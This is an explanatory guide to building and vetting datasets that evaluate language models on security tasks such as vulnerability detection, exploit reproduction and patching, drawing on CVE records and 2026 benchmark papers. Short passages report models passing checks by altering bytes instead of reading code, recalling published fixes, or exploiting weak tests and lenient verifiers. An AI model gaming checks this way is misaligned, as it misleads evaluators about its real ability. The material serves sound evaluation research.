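# Building Curated Datasets to Evaluate Language Models on Security Tasks

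## What a security evaluation dataset contains

A security evaluation dataset is a collection of test cases that measure how well a language model performs a security task, such as finding or repairing a flaw in a program. It is curated when people have selected, labelled and checked the cases for a stated purpose. Researchers and companies build their own when no public dataset fits the task they want to measure.

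Each test case in a dataset is called an item. It contains the material shown to the model, such as a function, a question or a whole repository of source code, and a way to judge the answer. Often this is a label, the answer the builders recorded as correct. Where many answers could be right, as with a code repair, builders instead supply a verifier, which is a program that runs the model's submission and checks whether it passes. Many also write a reference solution, their own answer to the item, to show that a solution exists and that the verifier accepts it. A benchmark is a dataset together with the rules for running a model on it and scoring the result, such as how long the model may work and which tools it has.

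### The tasks

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents, meaning language models that plan, use tools and act over many steps, and sorts the agents' uses in security into eleven families. Six tasks are enough to show how much dataset items differ from task to task.

Knowledge questions are the simplest items in these datasets. *MiST* (2026), a paper on training models for security, describes several sets of them. SecEval has over 2,000 multiple-choice questions in nine domains, which GPT-4 wrote from textbooks and official documentation. The computer-security part of MMLU, a general test, has 100 questions. Some sets require more than recall. In one part of CTI-Bench, a test of threat intelligence, the model reads a vulnerability record or a bug report and must identify the underlying type of weakness.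 The ten benchmarks in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) range from 60 to 3,000 items.

In vulnerability detection, the model determines whether code contains a flaw. An item may be a single function with a yes-or-no label, as in PrimeVul, a widely used set of C and C++ functions. It may also be an entire codebase with no hint of where to look. For this harder version, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counts a finding as correct only when the maintainer, the vendor or an independent check confirms it.

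Reproduction tasks start from a known flaw. The model gets a description of the flaw and the source code, and must produce a proof of concept (PoC), sometimes called a "proof of vulnerability", which is an input or script that triggers the flaw. CyberGym, the largest benchmark of this kind in the literature covered here, has 1,507 items from 188 projects. Using a flaw in an attack takes more work than triggering it, and *ExploitGym* (2026) tests that step separately. The agent receives the triggering input and must turn it into a working exploit.

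In a repair task, the model must change the code to remove the flaw without breaking the software. A verifier can rerun the PoC and the project's tests, but Lbath and colleagues treat passing both as necessary but not sufficient, because a patch can block one triggering input without fixing the cause. They therefore list patch checking as a separate task, in which the model must reject wrong fixes even when they pass the tests.

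Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The model may have to recover function names, data types or the protocol the program uses. Alert triage is the work of operations centres, where analysts watch logs and warnings from live systems. The model decides which alerts deserve attention and gathers the evidence for them. Often no test can be run to check the answer, so the label is an analyst's judgement.

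*ExploitGym* reports that the leading models do well on many benchmarks that involve reproducing flaws, patching them or solving capture-the-flag contests, which are staged hacking puzzles. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025 agents had discovered, validated and patched flaws in real software without human intervention. They also caution that a benchmark score on reproduced or deliberately inserted flaws does not establish what a system has achieved on real software. How far a score applies beyond the benchmark depends on what the builders put into its items.

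### The public records

Many items about real software begin with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public, uniquely numbered record of one known vulnerability in one product. The CVE Program's *Terminology* page defines a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw that results from a weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. Organisations around the world assign the numbers and publish the records. In November, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that more than 100,000 CVEs had been disclosed that year.

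A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is an entry in a public list of weakness types. The same type of mistake turns up in thousands of products, and each occurrence gets its own CVE but shares the same CWE. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* traces the list to an earlier one that arranged more than 1,500 real CVE records under about 290 types. The first public draft of CWE followed in March 2006.

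The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores, lists of affected products and weakness categories to CVE records. NIST has fallen behind on this work. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would promptly add these details only to CVEs that meet certain priority criteria. Other CVEs stay in the database without them until resources allow. NIST also stopped routinely giving its own severity score where the submitter had supplied one. A dataset builder who filters recent CVEs by the NVD's added fields will therefore lose cases for reasons unrelated to the flaws. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked the public in August for ideas on modernising the database for AI-driven research, so more changes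 may come.

The repaired code is in the software project's history. Developers record each change to the source as a commit, and the commit that repairs a vulnerability is called the fix commit. A dataset builder can use it to get the versions of the program from just before and just after the repair.

### One flaw, six records

The conclusions a dataset can support depend on which of these materials its items include. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 1,522 papers on vulnerability data, read 111 of them in depth, and explained the differences with one short piece of C code. They invented the code for this purpose, so readers can check every claim about it from the code alone.

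The function `parse_record` sets aside 64 bytes of memory as a buffer. It reads a length from the incoming data and copies that many bytes into the buffer with `memcpy(buf, src + 4, len)`. The sender chooses the length, and nothing checks it. A length of 65,535 makes the program write far past the end of the buffer and overwrite adjacent memory. Adding `if (len > sizeof(buf)) return -1;` before the copy fixes the flaw by making the function return early when the length exceeds the buffer size. A dataset can include this flaw in six forms.

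**Category.** The record gives CWE-787, a severity score, a file and a line. This shows that somebody assigned a category, but it proves nothing about the code. More than one category can also be correct. MITRE's *CWE-787* entry covers any write past the end or before the beginning of a buffer. Narrower entries under it cover copying without checking the size of the input (CWE-120) and overflowing a buffer on the stack, the memory a function uses for its local variables (CWE-121). `parse_record` fits all three, so a scorer that accepts only CWE-787 would mark a model wrong for correctly answering CWE-121.

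As a **labelled function**, the item is the text of `parse_record` with the tag "vulnerable". The tag records a claim that the function has a flaw, but not which statement is at fault, why, whether an attacker can reach it, or whether the claim is correct. In large collections, the tag is commonly a patch-derived label, meaning that a script found a fix commit and marked every function the commit changed. Fix commits often change functions that have no flaw, so some tags are wrong.

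A **written explanation** gives a reason for the label, for example that the sender controls the length and the code never checks it against the size of the buffer. A reader can follow and dispute that reason. The explanation may still be wrong, and it matters who wrote it. Models generated most of the explanations in the datasets that Nong and colleagues examined, so the label and its justification often come from the same source.

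**Patch.** The changed lines show where a developer with commit access to the project thought the code needed fixing. Some of those lines may have nothing to do with security. Even in this small example, the copying line appears as deleted and re-added only because a comment beside it was removed, and the new check is the only change in behaviour.

A patch also does not make the rest of the function safe. The repaired `parse_record` never compares the declared length with `n`, a second parameter that appears to be the size of the incoming message. If no other code checks it, a ten-byte message with a declared length of 60 bytes would pass the new test and make the program read past the end of the message. Nong and colleagues wrote the example to show a different flaw and do not discuss this one, but a dataset builder who labeled the repaired version "safe" could be mislabeling it.

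**Triggering input.** This is the PoC, a message that announces 65,535 bytes. Run it, and the overflow happens. That demonstrates that the faulty behaviour is reachable in the environment where the test took place, though other routes to the same fault may exist. A PoC also lends itself to automatic checking. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, write out the rule that CyberGym's verifier applies to a submitted input *x*, where *b⁻* is the program before the patch and *b⁺* the program after it:

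V(x) = 1 if *b⁻* crashes on *x* and *b⁺* does not; otherwise V(x) = 0.

A crash counts only if it is the memory error the item is about. The message that declares 65,535 bytes passes because the unpatched version overflows and the patched one returns early. A message that declares 40 bytes and contains 40 fails because neither version crashes. The ten-byte message also fails because it affects both versions the same way, so it isn't evidence of the flaw the patch removed.

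A **run-time trace** records what happened in one run. For example, a sanitizer, which is checking code that the compiler builds into a program, logs a write of 65,535 bytes where only 64 were available. Producing the trace requires a triggering input, and someone then has to interpret it. This is easy with a sanitizer report but much harder with a log of everything an AI agent did in an afternoon, because no line in that log marks an action as unsafe.

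### The evidence ladder

Nong and colleagues arrange these forms on an "evidence ladder", which runs from records that assert a flaw to records that demonstrate it. From bottom to top, the ladder consists of the category, the labelled function, the patch and the triggering input. The explanation and the trace are not on the ladder. An explanation gives more detail than a category, but it is still an assertion and doesn't demonstrate the flaw. A trace is an observation, but it depends on a triggering input that has already demonstrated the flaw.

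Stronger evidence generally takes more work to produce. A script can extract a patch-derived label from a commit with almost no effort. A working PoC requires security expertise and an environment in which the vulnerable version still builds and runs, and 78.9% of CVEs have no public PoC, according to a study that Nong and colleagues cite. An expert's written explanation is an exception, since it takes more work to obtain than a patch, which already exists. The work of producing a PoC also comes mostly at the start. Once it exists, anyone with the environment can rerun it, whereas checking a tag on a function means repeating the analysis.

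The ladder is more convincing as an argument about what a reader may conclude from each kind of record than as a statistical finding about real datasets. Nong and colleagues found that labels had received some independent check in 23 of the 24 executable datasets they coded, compared with 14 of the 36 code-sample datasets they could assess. They concede that the first figure is largely true by definition, because they counted running the code as a check. The argument holds for the `parse_record` example without these counts.

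The top of the ladder also has limits, because a hard-coded password or weak encryption does not make a program crash, and tests often cannot show whether such a flaw is present. An expert's reading of the code may then be the strongest evidence available. The ladder also ranks evidence about a single item, not usefulness. Someone training a detector would get more from a hundred thousand labelled functions than from one excellent exploit.

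Strong evidence is missing for two tasks that need exactly correct labels. Among the datasets that Nong and colleagues coded, none of those for locating a flaw in the code or naming its category relied on executable evidence.

### Training data and evaluation data

Training sets and evaluation sets contain the same kinds of record. A developer uses a training set to adjust a model so that it reproduces the labels, while an evaluation set is used to measure a model without changing it.

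If label errors in a training set are few and scattered, the rest of the data may outweigh them, but if they follow a pattern, the model learns the pattern. For example, a model trained on functions labeled from fix commits may learn what tends to change in a security commit rather than what makes code vulnerable. Nong and colleagues report that label errors lowered the F1 scores of three detectors by up to 20.7%, and that cleaning the labels recovered 10.4% on average. F1 combines the share of flaws a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A developer can discover this harm by testing the model on data with sound labels.

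The labels in an evaluation set are the standard for scoring, so a correct answer to a mislabelled item counts as wrong. If five items in a test of 100 are mislabelled, a model that answers every item correctly scores 95, while a model that shares the labeller's mistakes can score 100. Nobody could tell from these scores which model is better at security. The problem is worse when builders split one collection into training and test sets, because the model then gains points for repeating labelling errors it learned in training. An error rate that is tolerable in a training set may therefore ruin a test, particularly one meant to distinguish models with similar scores.

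Until recently, training and evaluation used different kinds of dataset. Of the 41 code-sample datasets that Nong and colleagues classified, 25 were used to train models, but none of the 24 executable datasets were. Executable cases are now being used for training too. Yang and colleagues turned public vulnerability records into runnable cases, had a model work through them, and trained only on the attempts whose final output passed the check. The resulting model solved 58.1% of CyberGym's items at pass@1 (the average success rate of a single attempt), compared with 29.6% for the model they started from.

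In runnable cases, a verifier does the job that labels do in other datasets, and its errors cause the same two kinds of harm. A verifier that accepts an invalid proof of concept inflates the score when it is used in a benchmark, and when it is used to select training examples, it teaches the model that the invalid answer was good. Dataset builders now also need to keep training and test cases separate, because both can come from the same source. Yang and colleagues took some of their training cases from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source software for crashes, and CyberGym's test items also draw on OSS-Fuzz.

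## Checking whether an existing dataset will do

Building a dataset can take months, so builders usually start by looking at datasets others have released. Nong and colleagues, who devised the evidence ladder, also compiled a broad inventory of them.

### The existing stock

They started with 2,112 candidate papers and kept 1,522 after excluding those that only ran a model on somebody else's data and those outside software security. They graded the 111 papers they read in full on a fixed form. They had a language model draft the grades, then checked every record against the paper. Of the 111 papers, 93 contribute a dataset and 18 study existing data.

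Of the 93 datasets, 41 consist of code samples, mostly single functions. Another 24 consist of executable artifacts such as PoCs and tests. The other 28 contain mainly patches, written explanations, vulnerability records or run-time traces.

Nong and colleagues graded 16 of the 24 executable datasets as "real-world", but only one of the 41 code-sample datasets. Their coding rule gives a lower grade, "mined/semi-real", to any function or file taken from a larger project. A set of single functions therefore cannot be graded "real-world", even if every flaw in it once shipped in a real product, so the low count does not mean that almost all the code samples were invented. The one code-sample dataset graded "real-world" contains whole smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), so each sample is the same unit that people deploy.

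As the survey notes, the result partly restates the rule, but the survey also reports the components separately. Of the 41 code-sample datasets, 20 take their flaws from real projects or CVE records, three keep the code in the unit people deploy, and two do both. These figures are more useful to a builder than the grade, because real flaws without their surrounding code may be enough to test whether a model recognises a dangerous function, but not to test whether it can audit a repository.

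The inventory has other limits. The 111 papers were chosen to favour influential datasets, rare types of data and papers about data quality, so one in 41 is not an estimate for the whole field. The inventory will also go out of date quickly, since 554 of the 1,522 papers appeared in only part of 2026. Published datasets are not always available to download. Sixty-two of the 93 were public, and 25 papers made no statement about availability. Only 12 of the 24 executable datasets were public, and executable datasets are the hardest to rebuild.

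### Why builders start again

Sometimes no existing dataset covers the task. Kozak and colleagues, whose work Nong and colleagues describe, wanted to detect insecure actions by coding agents, such as downloading a file without checking its integrity. Such actions do not show up in the finished code, so datasets of functions and patches did not help. Because no labelled dataset of agent behaviour existed, the team labelled 500 steps by hand before building a detector.

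Poor labels are an older complaint. Devign, a 2019 set of C functions, was labelled by security researchers. The paper rejected earlier collections because their labels came from static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it and often give wrong warnings. Years later, the PrimeVul paper still reported low label accuracy and many duplicated items in existing datasets.

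Public answers are a problem because a model may have seen the fix during training. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied SEC-bench, a set of 300 repair tasks based on public vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. It compared the agents' patches with the developers' published ones, using a similarity score that ignores comments and the wording of error messages. On average, 25% of the agents' patches were extremely similar to the originals. This suggests that the models remembered some fixes but doesn't prove it, because a similarity score can't distinguish a remembered fix from an obvious one. For example, many competent programmers would repair `parse_record` with the same length check. For their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and altered the surrounding code, so that copying the historical patch would no longer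 work.

Complaints about realism often concern how the model reaches the flaw. CyberGym and ARVO, another collection drawn from OSS-Fuzz, run programs through fuzzing harnesses, small programs that feed raw bytes to one part of a project. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can succeed on these tasks by altering bytes instead of reading the code. They also object that existing tasks reveal too much. SEC-bench supplies a sanitizer report and CyberGym a description of the flaw, and either can name the vulnerable function.

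Their third objection is to CyberGym's scoring. If the developers' patch leaves open another route to the same flaw and an agent finds it, the agent's input crashes the program both before and after the patch, and CyberGym scores it 0. Lee and colleagues responded with a dataset of 344 flaws from two browser JavaScript engines and the Linux kernel, which each have millions of lines of code. The best agent they tested solved 58%.

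Finally, a benchmark may be saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, is saturated. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists pass@1 scores of 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.96 for Sonnet 4.6, and 1.00 for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so Cybench cannot show which of the last two is better.

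This can mislead people who rely on the scores. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that several companies were building new tests of offensive skills.

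Some claims about saturation go too far. By late 2025, David Slater, co-founder of a company that simulates attacks with AI, had written off the public benchmarks as "totally saturated" (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). But the best scores that *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) had found by August were 93 on CVE-Bench, 83.6 on CyberGym, and, on the newer ExploitGym, only 25 with a two-hour limit and 35 with six hours. A high score can also come from lenient checking. One agent passed 97.3% of SEC-bench's tasks, which Shen and colleagues took as a reason to doubt the checks, not as proof that models had mastered repair.

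A study may need a new dataset even if it has no complaint about existing ones. In *Security in a Workflow*, Basu and Staron (2026) tested a system in which separate agents analyse a flaw, fix it and verify the fix. They assembled 25 CVEs in C programs instead of using BigVul, SVEN or a similar set because they wanted to control the amount of code, the difficulty, the match between vulnerable and repaired versions, and the documentation of each flaw. They chose five recent cases for each of five weakness types, from files of roughly 700 to 20,000 lines. BigVul and SVEN would have been a poor fit because both are collections of functions, according to Nong and colleagues.

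Basu and Staron gained control but ended up with a small dataset. With 25 items, one case moves a model's score by four percentage points, and they call the study exploratory. For the less demanding job of narrowing 25 candidate models to eight, they reused 80 questions from CyberMetric, a public test of security knowledge. The questions worked as a minimum requirement but could hardly have ranked the eight models, which all scored at least 95%.

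### Reading a comparison table

Papers that introduce a dataset usually compare it with earlier ones in a table. The builders choose the columns, and naturally they choose properties they worked on.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) presents 250 tasks in which an agent must find and repair flaws in a repository without being told what or where they are. A table in the paper compares CWE-bench with seven other repair benchmarks. It has the third most tasks, after CyberGym-E2E with 920 and SecProbe with 353. It covers the most weakness types (CWEs) and the most categories of the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of security risks for web applications, while LiveCVEBench covers the most programming languages. The counts of weakness types and OWASP categories overlap, because each OWASP category is a group of CWEs.

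The next column separates real codebases from those written by a language model, which only SecProbe uses. The column after that gives the source of the flaws, which is either public records or injection, meaning that the builders put the flaw into the code themselves. Injection counts in CWE-bench's favour here because there is no published fix for the agent to remember. However, injected flaws rank two grades below "real-world" ones on the realism scale that Nong and colleagues use. A column for whether the flaw arose naturally would have favoured PatchEval, LiveCVEBench and others that use public CVEs. "Injected" also covers different kinds of flaw, since PatchBench's are old, real flaws put in a new place.

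The last column lists what the agent receives. CWE-bench supplies a threat model, which describes the system and the attacks it should withstand. This is much less information than the triggering input PatchBench supplies, but more than CyberGym-E2E, which gives the agent nothing. The table doesn't show how the builders checked their verifiers or how many items outsiders can obtain. For CWE-bench, outsiders can obtain 100 of the 250 items.

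*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) compares its reverse-engineering benchmark, SRE-Bench, with seven others in a table that relies more on judgement. The table lists each benchmark's number of instances and average lines of code, whether reverse engineering is its main subject, and whether its builders prevented models from recognising the programs. It also rates the programs' complexity, in words such as "Toy Program", and their protection against analysis, as "Easy", "Textbook" or "Real-World".

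A reader can check the complexity rating against the lines of code beside it, but the protection rating has no such number. The count of instances also needs care, because builders can compile one program in many ways and count each version. The paper's text gives the number of distinct programs for the four benchmarks that focus on reverse engineering, and adding it as a column changes the comparison:

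| Benchmark | Instances | Distinct programs | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREBench | 432 | 48 | 526.2 |
| AgentRE-Bench | 13 | 13 | 63.5 |
| CrackMeBench | 12 | 12 | 36.1 |
| SRE-Bench | 262 | 19 | 16,915.8 |

SRE-Bench has twenty times as many instances as AgentRE-Bench but only six more programs. Its programs are far larger, so it is still the better choice for testing a model on realistic software, but it may not suit someone who needs many unrelated programs.

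### Reusing or repairing an existing set

*AgenticRepair* (2026) needed flaws on which to test a repair agent. It rejected CyberGym and ARVO because of their fuzzing harnesses, much as Lee and colleagues did, and adopted another existing dataset, SEC-bench, which triggers flaws through a program's normal entry points. This avoided having to reconstruct 300 vulnerabilities, but SEC-bench's fixes were public, which later worried Shen and colleagues.

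New datasets also create a problem for the field, because results from incompatible ones cannot be combined. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen sets of prompts that test whether models refuse to write malicious software. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and sort malware into different categories. In some, people judge what counts as a refusal, while in others language models do. Young and Moody declined to pool the refusal rates because the result would have been uninterpretable. Anyone merging the prompts would first have to work out each team's rules for including them.

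A new dataset may also measure what existing ones already measure. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found that a single common dimension explained 95.25% of the variation in ten models' scores across 23 security question tasks. Tasks within one benchmark can overlap too. EVMBench tests agents on finding, exploiting and patching flaws in smart contracts, and *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) dropped the patching tasks, partly to save computing costs. GPT-5.2 had scored 90.2% on them when told which mechanism was broken, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the flaw. This may not hold for other benchmarks. PatchBench gives agents a triggering input and a crash report, yet the best agents solve only about half the tasks under its stricter checks.

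Changing the scoring can sometimes make a saturated dataset useful again. *CT0* (2026) reports giving systems three attempts at each of 33 Cybench challenges, of which the two best systems solved 28 and 27. The researchers then switched to a mode that Cybench's builders had provided, so they did not have to write new challenges. This mode divides the 40 Cybench challenges into 171 guided subtasks. With one attempt per subtask and a small budget, the strongest model scored 56.1%. Some of the new headroom probably comes from the tighter limits, and scores from the two modes are not comparable.

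Builders can repair faulty items. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the repair to the fault, such as narrowing a description that fits several flaws or replacing an incomplete fix with a properly validated fixed version. Substituting a later release can introduce unrelated changes, so builders need to retest the repaired task with inputs that should pass and inputs that should fail. If the intended flaw remains uncertain, they should rebuild or remove the task.

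Correcting faulty tasks can change scores a great deal. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports pass rates before and after maintainers corrected tasks in Terminal-Bench, a general test of agents. One programming task went from 5% to 80%. Another fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because its verifier had been accepting wrong outputs. A dataset may therefore seem too hard or too easy because of defects that can be fixed.

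A dataset that the strongest systems have nearly solved can still be useful for testing other models. On the repaired coding benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks, but smaller, cheaper and open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) score between 52.9% and 88.2% on the hard portion. Some builders care about these models. Basu and Staron, for example, favoured open models partly because security practitioners had told them they were reluctant to send sensitive source code to an outside company's model.

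## Finding and selecting the cases

Some builders who make their own dataset collect flaws that other people have found, while others create new ones. Builders then discard many candidates because they cannot run them, cannot check them or want a different type of flaw.

### Flaws that other people found

The easiest source of cases is the history of open-source projects, from which a script can collect labels derived from patches. Nong and colleagues say this method made much larger datasets possible, including BigVul, CVEfixes and PatchDB. The flaws come from real software, but some of the labels are wrong, and the script finds only the fixes that somebody has linked to a vulnerability.

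Most CVE records have no such link. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *PoCEvolve*, searched 359,627 CVE records and found a link to a GitHub patch in 31,935, or about 9%. Some of the remaining records describe flaws that are in closed-source software or have no fix yet, but others are incomplete. *Can Highlighting Help GitHub Maintainers Track Security Fixes?* (2024) examined CVEs with a patch listed in GitHub's advisory database and found that the NVD page lacked the link for about 70% of them. A builder who searches only the NVD will miss many fixes that are public elsewhere.

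Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, started from GitHub's advisories instead. In each of their 500 tasks, an agent receives a weakness type and a repository and must name the files that contain the flaw. About 22% of the tasks have no CVE number, so a search of CVE records would have missed them. The team excluded fixes that changed only tests, documentation, build configuration or lock files, which record the exact versions of the other packages a project uses. It also excluded fixes that touched more than 50 files, advisories without a CWE category, and repositories that were no longer public. The tasks lean heavily towards Go, with 43% involving Go packages and only one involving a PHP package.

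Builders who start from CVE records can select cases by date, product and severity. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) did this for *CVE-Bench*, which tests whether agents can attack web applications. They considered CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept only those in free, open-source web applications. They dropped flaws that depend on one platform, such as Windows, and any they could not reproduce. Where nobody had published an exploit, they built one from the CVE's description and the patch. The finished benchmark has 40 CVEs, all rated critical (a severity score of at least 9 out of 10). Zhu and colleagues do not state how many CVEs they started with or how many they failed to reproduce, so readers cannot work out what share they kept.

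Bug-bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws, provide evidence that a flaw mattered to somebody. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes 25 systems containing 40 flaws that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. All the systems are open-source GitHub projects with public bounty reports, and 85% of the bounties became public in 2024 or 2025. Because an organisation confirmed and paid for each flaw, researchers can put a dollar value on an agent's findings, although a $10 bounty suggests that some of the flaws were minor. The reports often left out steps, so the team had to set up each system, turn the written instructions into a working exploit, and write a patch where there was none.

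Bounty reports can also reveal flaws that never received a CVE. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) examined 250 bounty reports and 250 security advisories without a CVE. Some of the advisories lacked one for good reason, since 78 duplicated another advisory and 61 described flaws with limited impact. But some maintainers confirmed a flaw and would not give it a CVE until somebody supplied a reproducible exploit. A dataset that uses only CVE records leaves out these confirmed flaws.

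Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score because the agent either obtains a secret string, the flag, or does not. Many also come with a record of how people performed. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) chose 40 challenges for *Cybench* from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each one, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This measure is more objective than the one in NYU CTF Bench, which uses points that competition organisers assign by judgement.

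Old challenges can stop working. For *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) collected 568 challenges from New York University's annual competition and validated 200. Older challenges often needed outdated software packages, and the team also had to check for files that had gone missing since the competition. Cybench's builders wrote a solution script for every challenge because many public challenges cannot be built or solved.

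The main objection to competition challenges is that they leave out much of the work of a real attack. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that the target is usually given, the flaw is known to exist and there are no active defences. A real attacker has to find a vulnerable machine among many others, and may need to combine several flaws to get further. Many challenges are also now too easy. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a February 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which the best models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges. An agent with internet access can also look up published solutions. *CTFusion* (2026) proposes testing agents on new challenges in live competitions instead.

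### Flaws that builders create or obtain privately

Injecting flaws into real software avoids published fixes and lets builders know where each flaw is and choose how many of each type to include. However, these flaws are made up, so they may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes developers actually make. The software may also contain real flaws that nobody has noticed, and the scorer may count an agent's correct report of one as a false alarm.

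Model-generated code is plentiful, but it usually has no CVE or fix commit, so builders who want to study its security have to work out for themselves which pieces are flawed. Nong and colleagues cite a study in which 4.3% to 6.0% of the working patches written by agents were vulnerable, even though nobody was trying to mislead the agents. At that rate, a builder would have to examine 1,000 working patches to find about 50 flawed ones.

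Builders who write whole programs from scratch know the intended flaws because they put them there. Older test suites such as Juliet are made up of small programs like this. Nong and colleagues cite evidence that artificial flaws are easier to detect than real ones, and that the ranking of detectors can reverse from one suite to another. The best tool on such a suite may therefore not be the best on real software. SRE-Bench shows that programs written from scratch don't have to be small.

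Proprietary cases come from a company's private material, such as closed source code, internal audits or past incidents. They are unlikely to be in a model's training data, and they may suit the company's needs better than public cases. But outsiders cannot inspect them or repeat the test. Sometimes only the selection is private. The dataset VulnRepairEval, for example, began with a list of public CVEs that an industrial partner's security experts had audited.

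### How many candidates survive

For *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted repair tasks they could check with a real exploit. They chose Python because its software is comparatively easy to set up. The partner's list had 449 CVEs, and 448 remained after the team cleaned up the references to fix commits.

The team then collected the 2,493 web pages that the NVD linked to for these CVEs. The paper's figure of about 2,500 "potential sources" refers to these pages, not to vulnerabilities. A language model sorted the pages by whether they contained a complete, runnable exploit, a detailed description or only a brief summary. Pages with runnable exploits covered 109 CVEs, or 24% of the 448. The team ran the exploits and found that the model had misclassified only one. Yet the final benchmark has 23 CVEs, about 5% of the 448, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why they dropped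 more than 80 others.

Requiring a published exploit eliminated the most CVEs, 339. Some of the rejected pages described the attack in enough detail for an expert to write the missing code. CVE-Bench's builders did this kind of work, so the 5% figure partly reflects how much effort the team chose to spend on each flaw.

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept a similar share of its candidates, 30 of 696 CVEs or about 4%, but for a different reason. Its agents receive only a CVE number for a flaw in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers, and must obtain the firmware, get it running and trigger the flaw. *ReproBench* considered flaws disclosed from 2020 to 2026 and required firmware that was still obtainable, enough public information to check an agent's work, and one of three flaw types: buffer overflow, command injection or authentication bypass. The final set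 has ten flaws of each type.

The paper's description suggests that the 696 had already passed the three filters. If so, most of the other 666 might have been usable, and the team may have left them out to keep the sample small and balanced. Each of five models attempted every case three times, so even 30 cases required 450 runs. Including the same number of cases for each flaw type makes the types easier to compare, but it does not show how common each type is.

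Builders can keep far more cases if they write the missing tests themselves. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) took 226 CVEs from an existing collection, CVE-Factory. Many of its security tests only looked for certain text in the source code, so a model could pass by adding a comment. The builders had a coding agent write new tests, and a script checked that the security test failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the repaired code, and that the ordinary tests passed on both. This worked for 215 of the 226 CVEs (95%). Five experts then reviewed and corrected the tests. But the new tests ran in environments that already existed for each task, so CVEs that nobody could get running had probably been dropped earlier.

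### Why runnable flaws are scarce

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* that 78.9% of CVEs have no public PoC. They collected 470,921 PoC reports from 13 databases and matched them by CVE number to 234,982 CVEs. Only 18.5% of the reports gave a CVE number, and some of the others concern flaws that have one, so the true share of CVEs without a PoC is probably lower. But a builder who searches by CVE number will face the same shortage.

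The share of flaws with a PoC varies widely by weakness type and severity. Among common types, it ranged from 43.8% for code injection to 10.3% for out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory outside the intended area. Such reads are hard to demonstrate because they often leak data without crashing the program. On the newer of the study's two severity scales, 13.9% of critical flaws had a PoC, compared with 4.1% of low-severity flaws.

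A builder may be unable to reproduce a flaw even when a PoC has been published. Dang and colleagues had security researchers try to reproduce 150 CVEs. The researchers reproduced 42 by following the reports alone and another 76 by using their own knowledge and tools. They failed on four of the 83 flaws triggered by code and 28 of the 67 triggered by interaction, such as a series of steps in a user interface. A builder who keeps only the flaws that are easy to reproduce will therefore collect mostly flaws that a script can trigger.

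A test included with a patch can show dataset builders what the program did wrong and what it should do now. Without one, they have to work this out from the code. Tran and colleagues retrieved patches for 26,803 CVEs and found that 70.2% contained no test files. The figure is approximate because they identified test files by looking for "test" or "tests" in the file path.

CyberGym avoided much of this difficulty by drawing its cases from OSS-Fuzz, which already has an input that triggers each flaw. Using this source limits the cases to flaws that automated crash testing can find.

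### Expanding a small set of seeds

SecCodePLT, introduced in *SECODEPLT* (2024), combines expert work with automatic expansion. Its builders began with the top 50 CWE categories, kept those with CVEs from the past five years and merged similar ones, which left 44. They then prepared verified examples, called seeds, each with a task description, a vulnerable and a repaired version of the code, and tests for both normal behaviour and the flaw.

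The builders wrote the Python seeds by hand because they found no existing set with enough real code and weakness types. For C and C++, they extracted functions from ARVO, which already supplied build scripts, triggering inputs and fixes. The Java seeds came from Juliet, where names such as "good" and "bad" reveal the answer, so the builders replaced them with random strings.

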